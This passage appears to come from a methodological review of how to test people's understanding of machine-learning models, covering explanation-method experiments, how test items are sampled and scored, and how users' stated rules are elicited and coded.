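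The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten returned for a test with a different method and dataset. Exclusions left 39 tests and 2,166 responses. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The models were right on about 81% and 83% of new cases, so without balancing, a participant who always gave the true answer would have predicted the models' outputs correctly about as often.

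Each test used LIME or one of four other explanation methods. Anchor gave a condition, such as the presence of a particular word, under which the model would very probably give the same output. The prototype method showed the most similar case from a stored set, and the decision boundary method showed a series of edits that would flip the output. A composite method combined LIME with the other three.

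In the forward test, users studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. They could not consult the examples while predicting.

In the counterfactual test, users saw an input, its true label, the model's output and an altered version of the input, and predicted the output for the altered version. Half of the alterations changed the model's output. In the second round, users could also see an explanation of the original output while predicting, but they had to work out what it implied for the altered input. The counterfactual test therefore mostly measures local understanding, while the forward test comes closer to measuring global understanding.

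The table gives the change in accuracy after users received explanations, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns group the responses by type of data and the last two group the same responses by type of test.

| Method | Census data | Film reviews | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
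| Anchor | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +1.68 ± 10.07 | +3.68 ± 9.67 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision boundary | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −1.93 ± 13.25 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +0.33 ± 10.30 | +3.80 ± 11.09 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only two of the twenty effects are distinguishable from zero. LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 points on the census data, and prototypes raised it by 9.53 points in the counterfactual tests. Neither result is overwhelming evidence, since twenty comparisons at the 5% level would produce one such result on average even if no method worked. The other methods may still help, because with about four tests for each combination of method and dataset, the intervals are so wide that most include gains of ten points or more.

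Before seeing any explanations, users already scored about 71% on the census data and 63% on the film reviews. They may have learned something about the models from the examples alone. They may also have misjudged some of the same cases as the models, which balancing does not correct for.

One film review shows how an explanation can help. The model rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and changed some other words, but kept "funny moment". LIME's explanation gave most of the positive weight to "funny" and "moment", which suggested that the output would stay the same. Among users with LIME or prototype explanations, three out of six predicted the output correctly before seeing the explanation and five out of six did afterwards. On another review, LIME gave tiny weights to all the words that changed, but the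 model's output flipped, and no explanation method improved users' accuracy.

Users also rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for how well they showed the reasons for an output. These ratings did not predict whether users would answer correctly. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on the film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on the census data. The composite explanations were among the most highly rated, yet they raised accuracy on the census data by only a third of a percentage point. Similarly, Rong and colleagues found in their 2022 survey that explanations generally improved how well users felt they understood, but had mixed effects on tests of actual understanding.

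Colin and colleagues object that every user made predictions first without explanations and then with them, so some of the improvement could come from practice. This is a fair objection, but practice can't have made a large difference, because users of several methods hardly improved. Colin and colleagues also object that users saw the true labels during training, because the labels serve no purpose in a test about the model and might bias people's answers.

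### Learning a model from images

Colin and colleagues avoided both problems in their 2021 experiments with 1,150 participants. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, or none, and nobody saw true labels. Participants studied five images with the model's outputs, predicted its outputs for seven new images without explanations, and repeated this twice with fresh examples. The explanations were heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to the output. To test whether any heatmap would help simply by making people look more carefully, a control group saw heatmaps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image and did not depend on the model.

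The experiments measured how useful an explanation method was after K training examples by comparing the accuracy of people who trained with and without it:

Utility-K = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them.

A value above 1 means that the explanations helped. The overall score combines the values from the three sessions. Because each value is a ratio, scores are hard to compare across tasks. If people already predict with 80% accuracy without explanations, even perfect predictions afterwards would give a value of only 1.25.

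In the first task, the model had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. It misclassified half of the images, so being able to recognize the animals did not help people predict its outputs. After three sessions, people who had trained without explanations predicted 62.9% of the outputs correctly, compared with 84.1% for those who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps. That gives a utility of 84.1 / 62.9, or about 1.34. People who saw the irrelevant heatmaps predicted slightly less accurately than those who saw none.

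The second task used leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't tell apart by shape. Three of the six heatmap methods helped, but less than in the first task, with overall scores of 1.11 to 1.13. A method called Saliency, one of the weakest on the huskies and wolves, was among the best here. In the third task, the model had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes and often failed, and no method improved people's predictions.

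Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which part of an image the model uses but not which feature of that part matters. Users can guess the rule when the snow behind an animal is highlighted, but when the ears of two similar foxes are highlighted, they still don't know what about the ears matters. In line with this, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Low faithfulness did not explain the failure on the foxes, and across the tasks, the standard computed measure of faithfulness was a poor predictor of which heatmaps helped people.

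In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the role of faithfulness more directly. They showed 200 participants wiggly curves and told them an AI sorted the curves into two classes. In fact there was no AI, and a curve's class depended on whether a particular stretch, marked by a heatmap, contained an added peak or an added valley. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without.

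The heatmaps stayed on the screen during the test, but they could not reveal the answer because they marked only a location. Participants needed to have learned for themselves that a peak meant one class and a valley the other. So a researcher can show explanations during a test and still measure learning, provided that the explanations do not determine the answer.

Participants predicted 69% of the outputs correctly on average when the heatmaps marked exactly the right stretch, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% when the heatmaps overlapped the right stretch by 85%, 70% and 55%, respectively. The difference between fully correct and 85% correct heatmaps was too uncertain to count as an effect, but the drop at 70% was clear. Even with fully correct heatmaps, some people scored very well while others stayed near chance, so a perfectly faithful explanation gave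 only some participants a working understanding of the rule.

### How people reach their answers

A correct prediction doesn't show how the user arrived at it. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, studied this with two small neural networks, one that graded wines as low or high quality and one that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Each input had six attributes, such as a wine's alcohol content. Participants learned about the networks from surrogate models. Some saw a decision tree, some saw a list of weights to multiply by the attributes before adding up the results, and others saw a mixture of the two. The surrogates agreed with the networks on 90% of the test cases.

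The researchers first asked 24 students to think aloud. Students with the decision tree followed its branches, or tried to recall them when the tree was hidden. Some of those with weights did rough sums, skipping the attributes with small effects. Others ignored the numbers and remembered only which class each attribute counted towards. One student relied mostly on a mushroom's width counting towards one class and its height towards the other.

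In the main study, 340 people made predictions both with and without the explanation on the screen. The tree group was much more accurate when they could see the tree, scoring 74.8% with it and 63.9% without it for wines, and 78.7% and 63.9% for mushrooms. Hiding the explanation made no significant difference for the weights group. With it hidden, they predicted 72.3% of the wine outputs correctly, compared with 63.9% for the tree group.

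This is direct evidence that testing people with an explanation in view measures something different from testing them without it. People were 11 to 15 points more accurate while they could see the decision tree. Their lower score without it is a better estimate of what they had learned about the network.

The same participants also did the editing version of the counterfactual task, in which they changed one attribute to try to flip the network's output. For wines, they succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with the tree. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that counterfactual tasks are harder than forward ones because people have to reason backwards. That is plausible, but the scores alone can't prove it, because guessing would be right half the time in the forward task and editing has no such baseline. People could also reason correctly from the explanation and still fail.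 For example, moving a wine's alcohol content just past the tree's threshold would change the tree's output but might not change the network's.

Many participants seem to have taken the shortcut of repeating an earlier edit. Some students in the think-aloud study did this, for example by raising the alcohol content again. In the researchers' computer simulation of how people reason in these tasks, this habit accounted for about 43% of the tree group's edits. Repeating an edit was the least successful strategy, but it sometimes works. When it does, the success shows only that the user has a change that flips some outputs, not that they know when it will do so.

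The same team applied this approach to local explanations in *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), which tested 335 people on inputs with five attributes. One group saw signed scores, which show how strongly each attribute counted and in which direction. Another saw importance scores, which show only the strength, and a third saw no explanations. The researchers then inferred each person's strategy by finding which of several simulated strategies best matched their answers.

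When signed scores were on the screen, the answers of everyone who did not appear to be guessing fitted one strategy, adding up the scores, which works perfectly for the loan model. A right answer reached this way shows that the user can read the display. When the researchers hid the scores, between 32% and 65% of this group, depending on the dataset, still seemed to estimate each attribute's contribution from memory and add up the estimates. The rest compared the new case with earlier ones on a few attributes that had seemed to matter.

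People with importance scores reasoned in more varied ways, even when the scores were visible:

| Strategy | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Work out each attribute's direction from past cases and add up the contributions | 37–39% |
| Ignore the explanation and compare a few fixed attributes with past cases | 22–35% |
| Compare the attributes marked as most important with past cases | 18–37% |
| Look for patterns in the scores and ignore the attributes' values | 3–7% |

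*Ranges across three datasets.*

About a quarter to a third of these users apparently did not use the explanation. Their correct answers may still reflect some global understanding, because they had used examples to learn which attributes mattered, but those answers are not evidence that the explanation worked. The users who looked only at the scores misread the explanation, because an attribute's importance depends on its value, but they would still have been right sometimes.

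Even with the explanations removed, people who had trained with either kind of score generally predicted better than people who had never seen explanations. This comparison is more informative about global understanding than how much better people predicted while they could see the explanations.

The shares in the table are estimates, because the researchers did not ask the 335 participants how they had reasoned. The list of strategies came from a think-aloud study with 20 students, so the method would assign anyone who reasoned differently to the closest strategy on the list. Each estimate is also based on only 18 answers. Random guessing was the best fit for about 14% of participants, who may not have been trying or may have used a strategy nobody had thought of.

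The pattern of a person's answers can reveal more than the number they get right. Suppose one user believes the refused applicant's rule, which gets six of the eight loan outputs right, and another believes that the model refuses all large loans and approves all small ones. The second user also gets six right, but is wrong about a different two applications, both without a co-signer. The two users have the same score but would give opposite answers for half of the applications in the table.

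## Which inputs a test has to cover

To distinguish two users who have the same score but believe different rules, a researcher has to include applications on which the rules disagree. But a test can include only a few inputs, between 16 and 32 in the experiments by Hase and Bansal and by Baer and colleagues. A claim about all inputs is therefore based on a small sample, and its meaning depends on how the researcher chose that sample.

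A small sample can still be informative if the researcher draws items at random, because the precision of the score depends on the number of items and hardly at all on the number of possible inputs. A test with 20 random applications measures a user's accuracy about as precisely for a model with a billion possible inputs as for one with a thousand. But it may include few or no applications of a rare kind.

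### Common inputs dominate the score

Suppose 90% of the bank's applicants have no co-signer. Prior defaults and large loans each occur in half of all applications, independently of each other and of co-signers. One user believes the model refuses applicants with a prior default. Another believes the refused applicant's rule, that the model refuses applicants with a prior default and no co-signer.

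For applicants without a co-signer, both rules always match the model. For those with a co-signer, the model refuses large loans and approves small ones. The first user expects it to refuse the half who have defaulted, and the second expects it to approve everyone. Each is right half the time, no better than a coin. Across all applicants, each user's accuracy is

0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%.

This calculation weights each prediction by how common the input is. In general,

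weighted accuracy = Σ P(x) × 1[u(x) = f(x)],

where P(x) is the share of inputs that are x and u(x) is the user's prediction for x. Both rules get six of the eight rows in the loan table right, or 75%, because that count gives every row the same weight.

The weights can change while the user's mental model stays the same. If the bank started encouraging co-signers and half of its applicants brought one, both users' accuracy would fall from 95% to 75%. A researcher who reports global understanding over a range of inputs therefore needs to state the weights as well as the range.

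Correcting for lucky matches does not help here. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which researchers often use to compare two people's labels for the same material:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa adjusts for chance agreement, which is how often the user and the model would match if each gave answers at their usual rates but independently of the other. The model refuses half of all applicants, so chance agreement is 50% for both users, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.9, which would normally count as excellent agreement. A third user, who knows the full rule but makes a careless mistake on one application in 20, gets the same value, because kappa doesn't measure where the user and the model disagree.

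| User's rule | All applicants | Kappa | No co-signer | Co-signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if prior default | 95% | 0.9 | 100% | 50% |
| Refuse if prior default and no co-signer | 95% | 0.9 | 100% | 50% |
| Full rule, with random slips | 95% | 0.9 | 95% | 95% |

Scoring each region separately shows the difference. Among applicants with a co-signer, kappa is 0 for both incomplete rules but still 0.9 for the full rule with slips.

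### Choosing the items

If a researcher draws items at random from real applications, the test has the natural mix of cases, so the score estimates how often the user will be right in practice. A branch manager might want to know that. But random sampling is a poor way to find gaps in the user's understanding. A sample of 20 applications includes two with a co-signer on average, and none 12% of the time. A user with either incomplete rule would get a perfect score 36% of the time. Even if all 20 answers are correct, the researcher can say with 95% confidence only that the user is wrong about less than 14% of applicants.

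Taking equal numbers from each region solves this problem. If a test has ten applications without a co-signer and ten with one, a user with an incomplete rule would get all of the first ten right and about five of the second ten. The researcher can report both scores and still estimate accuracy in practice by weighting them 90 to 10. This estimate can be less precise than one from the natural mix, because half of the items come from a region that counts for only a tenth of the estimate.

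Researchers already over-sample rare cases that interest them. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) gave each participant ten items that the model got right and six that it got wrong, to see more clearly whether people over-relied on it. Training a worse model would also have produced more errors, but they would have been unrealistic for a system that anyone would use.

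In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had participants predict a model's prices for ten typical New York apartments and then for two with more bathrooms than bedrooms, for which the model's prices were much too high. The researchers analysed the two unusual apartments separately. In an average over all twelve, those two would have made up only a sixth of the score.

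Sampling by region requires the researcher to know the regions. That is easy with the loan table, but someone studying an opaque model may not know that co-signers matter. A researcher can also narrow the claim. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), which substitutes language models for human users, uses two datasets with 28 labels each. Learning how a model uses all 28 would take too many examples, so each test covers three labels, and its results apply only to the choice among those three.

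Cases near the decision boundary, where a small change in the input flips the output, show how precisely a user knows the model's thresholds. Suppose the bank counts a loan as large above $20,000, but a user thinks the limit is $25,000. For applicants with a co-signer, this user is wrong only about loans between the two amounts. A test using only loans just above and below $20,000 would reveal the mistake, but the low score would greatly understate how often the user is right overall.

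Researchers often create such cases by editing real inputs, and the results can be unnatural. One of Hase and Bansal's altered film reviews described a film as "vibrant with devoid events". They acknowledge that no real review would use such words, but they kept these inputs to test all possible model behaviour. Such an input would have almost no weight in a test meant to estimate accuracy on real reviews.

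To find out which rule a user has in mind, a researcher can choose cases on which rival rules disagree. Three applications are enough to separate the model's rule from three plausible mistakes:

| Application | Model | Refuse if prior default | Refuse if prior default and no co-signer | Refuse if large loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 2: large loan, no default, no co-signer | approve | approve | approve | refuse |
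| Case 6: large loan, no default, co-signer | refuse | approve | approve | refuse |
| Case 7: small loan, prior default, co-signer | approve | refuse | approve | approve |

Each column has a different pattern. Someone guessing at random would match the model's pattern one time in eight, so an actual test needs several items of each kind. The number of correct answers is also a poor measure of accuracy in practice. The user who expects a refusal after any prior default gets only one of these three cases right but is right for 95% of applicants.

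Psychologists developed this method to study how children reason. In the balance-scale task, a child sees blocks at various distances from the pivot of a beam and predicts which side will go down, or whether the beam will stay level. The correct rule multiplies weight by distance. *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015) describes simpler rules proposed by the psychologist Robert Siegler, such as looking only at the number of blocks. When the distances are equal, all of Siegler's rules give the right answer, so researchers cannot use those items to tell which rule a child is following.

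On some items, a child who understands more scores lower. Suppose one side of a balance scale has more blocks, the other side's blocks are further out, and the side with more blocks goes down. A child who only counts blocks always gets this right, while a child who knows that distance also matters but can't combine the two, and so guesses, is right a third of the time.

Siegler assigned each child to the rule that best matched their answers. As Hofman and colleagues point out, this method has no statistical model of error and, like the strategy matching in *CoAX*, it can miss rules that nobody listed. For example, later researchers proposed that some children add weight and distance instead of multiplying them. Latent class analysis avoids both problems by using the answers to estimate how many groups of people there are and how likely each group is to give each answer. But it needs many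 participants because its estimates for small groups are imprecise.

Hofman and colleagues found that a model with distinct rules best fit the answers of 779 children who took a paper test. For 808 children who played an online version with feedback and time pressure, the best model also included how unequal the two sides were. A user of an AI system may likewise follow a rule only roughly and do better on clear cases than close ones.

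### What coverage means

A researcher also has to choose which cases to explain to users. In their 2016 paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a method for this called submodular pick, which selects as many cases as the user has patience for. It first gives each feature j an overall importance,

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|),

where Wᵢⱼ is the feature's weight in the explanation of case i. The coverage of a set of cases is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations. The method repeatedly adds the case that raises coverage most, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage. In an experiment where people chose the better of two text classifiers after seeing explanations of a few documents, those who saw documents picked this way chose correctly more often than those who saw random ones.

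This kind of coverage counts features rather than regions of the input space. It suits text, where each explanation mentions a few words out of thousands, but works badly for the loan model. The SHAP scores for case 3 give all three facts some weight, so that application alone achieves full coverage, and adding one with a co-signer would not increase it.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, defined coverage over inputs instead, for the Anchor rules that Hase and Bansal later tested. For a rule A that explains case x,

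precision = P(f(z) = f(x) | A applies to z)

coverage = P(A applies to z),

where z is an input drawn at random from a chosen distribution. In the paper, a rule needs a precision of at least 95%, and the method prefers the qualifying rule with the largest coverage. For data in tables, the random inputs come from a set of real cases, so common cases count most.

Among the bank's applicants, "prior default and no co-signer" guarantees a refusal, with 100% precision and 45% coverage. "Prior default" alone has exactly 95% precision and 50% coverage, so it also qualifies as an anchor, and its larger coverage makes it the preferred one. "No prior default" predicts approval equally well. Together these two anchors cover every applicant but leave out co-signers, so a user who learned them would have the first incomplete rule. If the eight rows of the loan table had equal weight, both anchors would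 have only 75% precision and neither would qualify.

On real data, anchors often cover much less. For a model that predicted whether people released from prison would be rearrested, one randomly chosen anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average. Ten anchors chosen to cover as many cases as possible covered about half. Anchors are especially narrow near a decision boundary. For example, a model's prediction about one man's income, made with a probability of only 57%, needed an anchor with nine conditions.

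Ribeiro and colleagues also tested anchors with 26 students, who predicted a model's outputs for ten random cases after each round of explanations. The students could answer "I don't know", so the researchers reported both how many cases they answered and how many of those they got right. On the income data, students who had seen one anchor answered 43% of cases and got all of those right. Students who had seen one LIME explanation answered 89% of cases and got 68% of those right.

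The anchor group knew the limits of what it had learned, which is valuable. But if everyone had guessed on the remaining cases and been right half the time, accuracy would have been about 72% with an anchor and 66% with LIME, and the gap would have shrunk from 32 points to about five. Reporting precision and coverage together would prevent researchers from mistaking good knowledge of a small region for global understanding.

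### How much a short test can show

Even with well-chosen items, one person's score on a short test is imprecise. If someone's true accuracy is p and the test has n items, the standard error of their score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true accuracy of 70% and 20 items, that is about 10 percentage points, so scores between 50% and 90% would be unsurprising.

| Two-way items | Standard error at 70% accuracy | Chance that a guesser gets at least 75% |
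|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 points | 14% |
| 16 | 11 points | 4% |
| 20 | 10 points | 2% |
| 32 | 8 points | 0.4% |

A guesser gets 15 or more out of 20 about 2% of the time, so a cut-off of 15 would pass about four out of 200 guessers. It would also exclude most people with some understanding, since someone whose true accuracy is 70% reaches it only 42% of the time.

Longer tests measure differences between people more reliably. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. *Power Contours* cites the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts that making a test k times as long raises its reliability from r to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For example, doubling a test's length would raise its reliability from 0.6 to 0.75. The gain may be smaller than predicted if participants get tired.

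Averaging over many people makes a group's score more precise, but only for the items they saw. If 200 users all see the same 20 applications, the researcher has 4,000 answers about only 20 applications. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, analysed the same problem in brain imaging, where researchers often generalise from a few pictures or words to a whole category. Ignoring the variation between items makes the evidence look too strong, and adding participants makes this worse. The remedy is to use more items or give different people different ones.

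Hase and Bansal gave everyone in each domain the same items so that differences in difficulty would not distort their comparisons, even though this widened their confidence intervals. They calculated those intervals by resampling both users and items, which accounts for the chance that another set of items would have given a different result.

A group's average score can be precise without describing anyone in the group. A mean of 70% could come from a group in which everyone has a true accuracy of 70%, or from one in which 40% of people know the rule and get everything right while the other 60% guess. The spread of the scores distinguishes the two: on a 20-item test, the standard deviation would be about 10 points in the first group and 26 in the second. Baer and colleagues found a standard deviation of 24 points among people who saw fully correct heatmaps, which is close to that of the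 second group.

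## Asking users to state the rule

Researchers can also ask users to describe in their own words how a model decides, which gives a stated rule. A user who says that the bank refuses people with a prior default unless somebody co-signs has answered for all eight rows of the loan table in one sentence, and the researcher then knows to ask about large loans with a co-signer. A stated rule can also reveal a belief missing from the researcher's list of likely mistakes. But the researcher has to interpret what users say, and users may not describe the rule they actually follow.

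### Ways of asking

The easiest method is to ask an open question at the end of an experiment, such as "What pattern did the AI use?" This works with hundreds of participants, but many answers are only a few words long, and the researcher can't ask what they meant, as an interviewer could. Interviews are led by the researcher, whereas Sanchez and colleagues classify thinking aloud and teach-back, in which users explain the system back to the researcher, as participant-led.

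*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) lists eleven methods and discusses their weaknesses. Thinking aloud yields a lot of detail but takes a long time to transcribe and analyse, and the value of an interview depends heavily on the interviewer's skill. Card sorting shows only which ideas a person considers similar, whereas a diagram can show any kind of relation. For example, a user might group the cards for "prior default" and "co-signer", but a diagram with an arrow labelled "cancels" would show how they think the two are connected.

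Users can also look for planted mistakes in a description someone else wrote. If a description of the loan model includes the false claim that a co-signer never hurts an application, a user who knows the rule will object. This helps people who know more than they can easily put into words, but the researcher has to decide in advance which mistakes to plant.

Another approach is to ask users how they would change or repair the system. Suppose the bank wants to make sure adding a co-signer never turns an approval into a refusal. A user who knows the rule can suggest approving large loans with a co-signer when there is no prior default. The refused applicant would say the model already works that way. Speith and colleagues point out that people must articulate what they know to explain a system, but not to intervene on it. So a user who can't put the rule into words may still be able to correct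 the right entry in a table.

*How to Answer Why* (2020) proposes collecting mental models as constraint-based rules to make answers easier to compare. Researchers could then measure how an explanation changes a user's mental model. The paper leaves open whether this format fits what people believe.

Asking users to state the rule can change what they know. *Metrics for Explainable AI* notes that explaining something to oneself helps one learn it. *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) describes a 1990 experiment in which people learned which stimuli went together. On a later test, they seemed aware of 18% of the relationships if nobody had asked them during learning, and 77% if they had reported their awareness throughout. A researcher who wants to test both users' predictions and their ability to state the rule should therefore ask for the rule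 after the prediction test, even though users then have to answer from memory.

Few researchers seem to choose their method for reasons like these. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reviewed 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems and found that the choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on any theory of mental models.

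### Scoring an answer

When the researcher knows the model's rule, coders can mark each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the rule. This takes judgement because, as the same review found, people often describe AI systems by analogy or as if they were human. If a user says that the bank's computer "gets suspicious when people bring help for a big loan", a coder has to decide whether the user means that the computer refuses the loan.

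Two coders therefore usually work independently on at least some of the answers. Baer and colleagues had two people sort all 200 of their participants' answers into "correct", "incorrect" and "none". They agreed on 173 (86.5%) and settled the other 27 by discussion. Cohen's kappa was 0.745, which implies that the coders would have agreed on about 47% of answers by chance. That figure is high because most answers were incorrect, and two coders who often wrote "incorrect" would often match.

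Marking a user's stated rule as simply right or wrong gives no credit for a partly correct one. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) uses two concepts that allow finer scoring. Soundness is the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is how much of the system the explanation describes ("the whole truth"). The paper applied these concepts to explanations that a system gives its users, but they apply equally well to explanations that users give.

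For the loan model, soundness can be measured as the share of a stated rule's predictions that are correct, and completeness as the share of applications for which the rule makes a prediction. Precision and coverage are calculated the same way for an anchor. The table shows both scores for two partial rules, first with all eight rows weighted equally and then for the bank's real applicants, 10% of whom have a co-signer.

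| Stated rule | Soundness, rows | Completeness, rows | Soundness, applicants | Completeness, applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "With a co-signer, it refuses large loans and approves small ones." | 100% | 50% | 100% | 10% |
| "It refuses people with a prior default unless somebody co-signs, and approves everyone else." | 75% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

The user who talks only about co-signers says nothing false but leaves out most applicants. The other user's rule covers every applicant but is wrong about large loans with a co-signer. The two need different corrections, and a single score can hide this. Kulesza and colleagues scored participants by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones. If each row counts as a statement, both users score four, the first with four right and none wrong, and the second with six right and two wrong. A prediction test on all eight rows would not distinguish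 them by total score either, because the first user would guess on the other four applications and get two right on average, for a total of six.

The score also depends on which unit is counted. *Metrics for Explainable AI* suggests breaking both the user's explanation and an expert's into concepts, relations and propositions, then measuring how much they overlap. Its example, an explanation of a car's cruise control, contains ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions. Dividing the number of shared propositions by the number in the expert's explanation measures completeness, and dividing it by the number in the user's explanation measures soundness. But a user who says that the bank "looks at defaults, loan size and co-signers" has named every input correctly and would get full marks for concepts, even though that statement doesn't predict any outputs.

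### Describing a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues found this kind of gap in a 2013 study. They gave 17 people without a background in computer science up to eight song recommendations from a working prototype. The prototype found artists through listeners with similar tastes, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs by those artists. Participants received paper explanations that varied in soundness and completeness. A less sound explanation might describe one simple tree instead of the 100, while a less complete one left out parts of the process.

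After each song, a researcher asked users why the system had recommended it, and users completed a questionnaire at the end. Two coders tested their coding scheme on two full transcripts and agreed on 83% of the codes that either of them applied. One researcher then coded the remaining transcripts.

The best participant's description of the system scored 8.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. Three of the four highest scores came from people given explanations that were both highly sound and highly complete, and only people in this group correctly described how the system chose songs. Some of the lowest scores came from people given highly sound but incomplete explanations. With four or five people in each group, these differences are only suggestive.

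The mistakes are more informative. Every participant at some point thought the system used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though everyone had a sheet listing all the song features it could use. Participants also talked much more about features than about how the system combined them, and some named a single feature as the whole reason for a recommendation. They knew something about the system's inputs but much less about how its outputs depended on them.

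The scores mix local and global understanding, because remarks about individual songs counted as much as answers to the questionnaire. The study also had no prediction test, so it can't show whether people who described the system well could have predicted its choices. Kulesza and colleagues mention their earlier study in which participants who developed better mental models also controlled a recommender better.

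### Predicting well and naming the wrong rule

In 2026, Baer and colleagues compared the predictions and stated rules of the same people. Participants classified curves with heatmaps that were between 55% and 100% correct. A curve's class depended on an added peak or valley that took up 30 of its 200 points. The rest of the curve varied at random, with bumps of about the same size. After predicting the last curve, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. An answer counted as correct only if it named the local peaks or valleys.

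| Heatmap correctness | People | Prediction accuracy | Right rule | Wrong rule | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 | 33 | 13 |

Both measures fell sharply between 85% and 70% but changed little below that. Accuracy was 1.9 points lower at 55% than at 70%, and the data rule out a drop of ten points or more. Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which hardly anyone can work out the rule. In the two groups with the least correct heatmaps, nobody predicted more than 75% of the outputs correctly, whereas 23 people with fully correct heatmaps predicted at least 80%.

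Of those 23 people, 12 named the right rule, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Lucky guessing can't account for the 11 who predicted well without naming the right rule. A guesser has about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more out of 20, so guessing would produce about 0.2 such scores among the 37 people in this group who didn't name the right rule.

The two measures were still closely related in this group. Only two of the 28 people who scored below 80% named the right rule. The relation was weaker with 85% correct heatmaps, where 17 people named the right rule but only eight of them reached 80%.

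Participants could see the heatmap throughout the test, so the prediction score measures how well they classified curves with the important part highlighted. This makes it limited evidence of global understanding. Removing the heatmap would not have solved the problem, because even someone who knew the rule would have struggled to tell the added peak or valley from the random ones. In this experiment, the stated rule may therefore be better evidence of what people had learned about the AI as a whole. By that measure, 27% of people shown perfectly correct explanations understood it.

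Participants judged their own understanding more generously. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% correctness, that share fell only to 40% and 37%, although average accuracy was close to guessing. Only two of the 48 people in the 55% group could name the rule.

This question was one of five ratings of the explanations. The ratings correlated strongly with one another (between .65 and .83) but at most .24 with prediction accuracy, averaged across the groups. The correlations with accuracy were between .28 and .43 in the group shown fully correct heatmaps, and most were near zero in the other groups. Within the fully correct heatmap group, they were .21 to .33 among people above 80% accuracy and −.15 to .10 among those below it. These subgroups are small, but this evidence suggests that the ratings were least informative about the people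 who had failed to learn the rule.

### Why good predictors might name the wrong rule

One possibility is tacit knowledge, which guides what people do but is hard to put into words. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people control computer-simulated systems, such as a sugar factory. Practice made them better at controlling the systems but no better at answering questions about them. Spoken or written instruction improved their answers but not their control. When people received instruction and also talked through what they were doing, their control did improve.

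In *Negative correlations between control performance and verbalizable knowledge*, Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) offered a simpler explanation for one part of this pattern, the finding that the best controllers sometimes gave the worst answers. They proposed that people who control a system well see less of its range of behaviour, so they have less to report. Two experiments supported this, though only under certain conditions. This explanation can't account for the results of Baer and colleagues, because their participants all saw 40 curves however well they predicted.

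Shanks and St. John doubt that much learning of this kind is unconscious. They argue that researchers have to ask about the knowledge people actually used, which may differ from the rule the researchers had in mind. In a 1987 experiment they discuss, people pressed buttons to show where a target had appeared on a screen. Its position on every seventh trial followed from four of the previous six positions. People got faster at finding it, but nobody could state a rule. However, the position on the sixth trial alone made some positions twice as likely as others on the seventh. People who had noticed this pattern would have been faster, but the experimenters would not have counted it as a correct answer.

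The same may have happened with the curves. A participant might have judged whether the highlighted part was higher or lower than the rest. This rule would often give the right class, because an added peak lifts the curve, but a coder might well mark it as wrong.

Baer and colleagues also consider that some people may have learned to use the heatmap without forming an accurate picture of how the AI decided. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the highlighting and no feature of the curve. One person wrote that the AI "focused on the hot areas".

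The answers and their coding are also noisy. An abstract shape is hard to describe in a sentence or two, and a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct even if the person did not know which class had them. This noise is a serious concern because the coders initially disagreed on more than one answer in eight.

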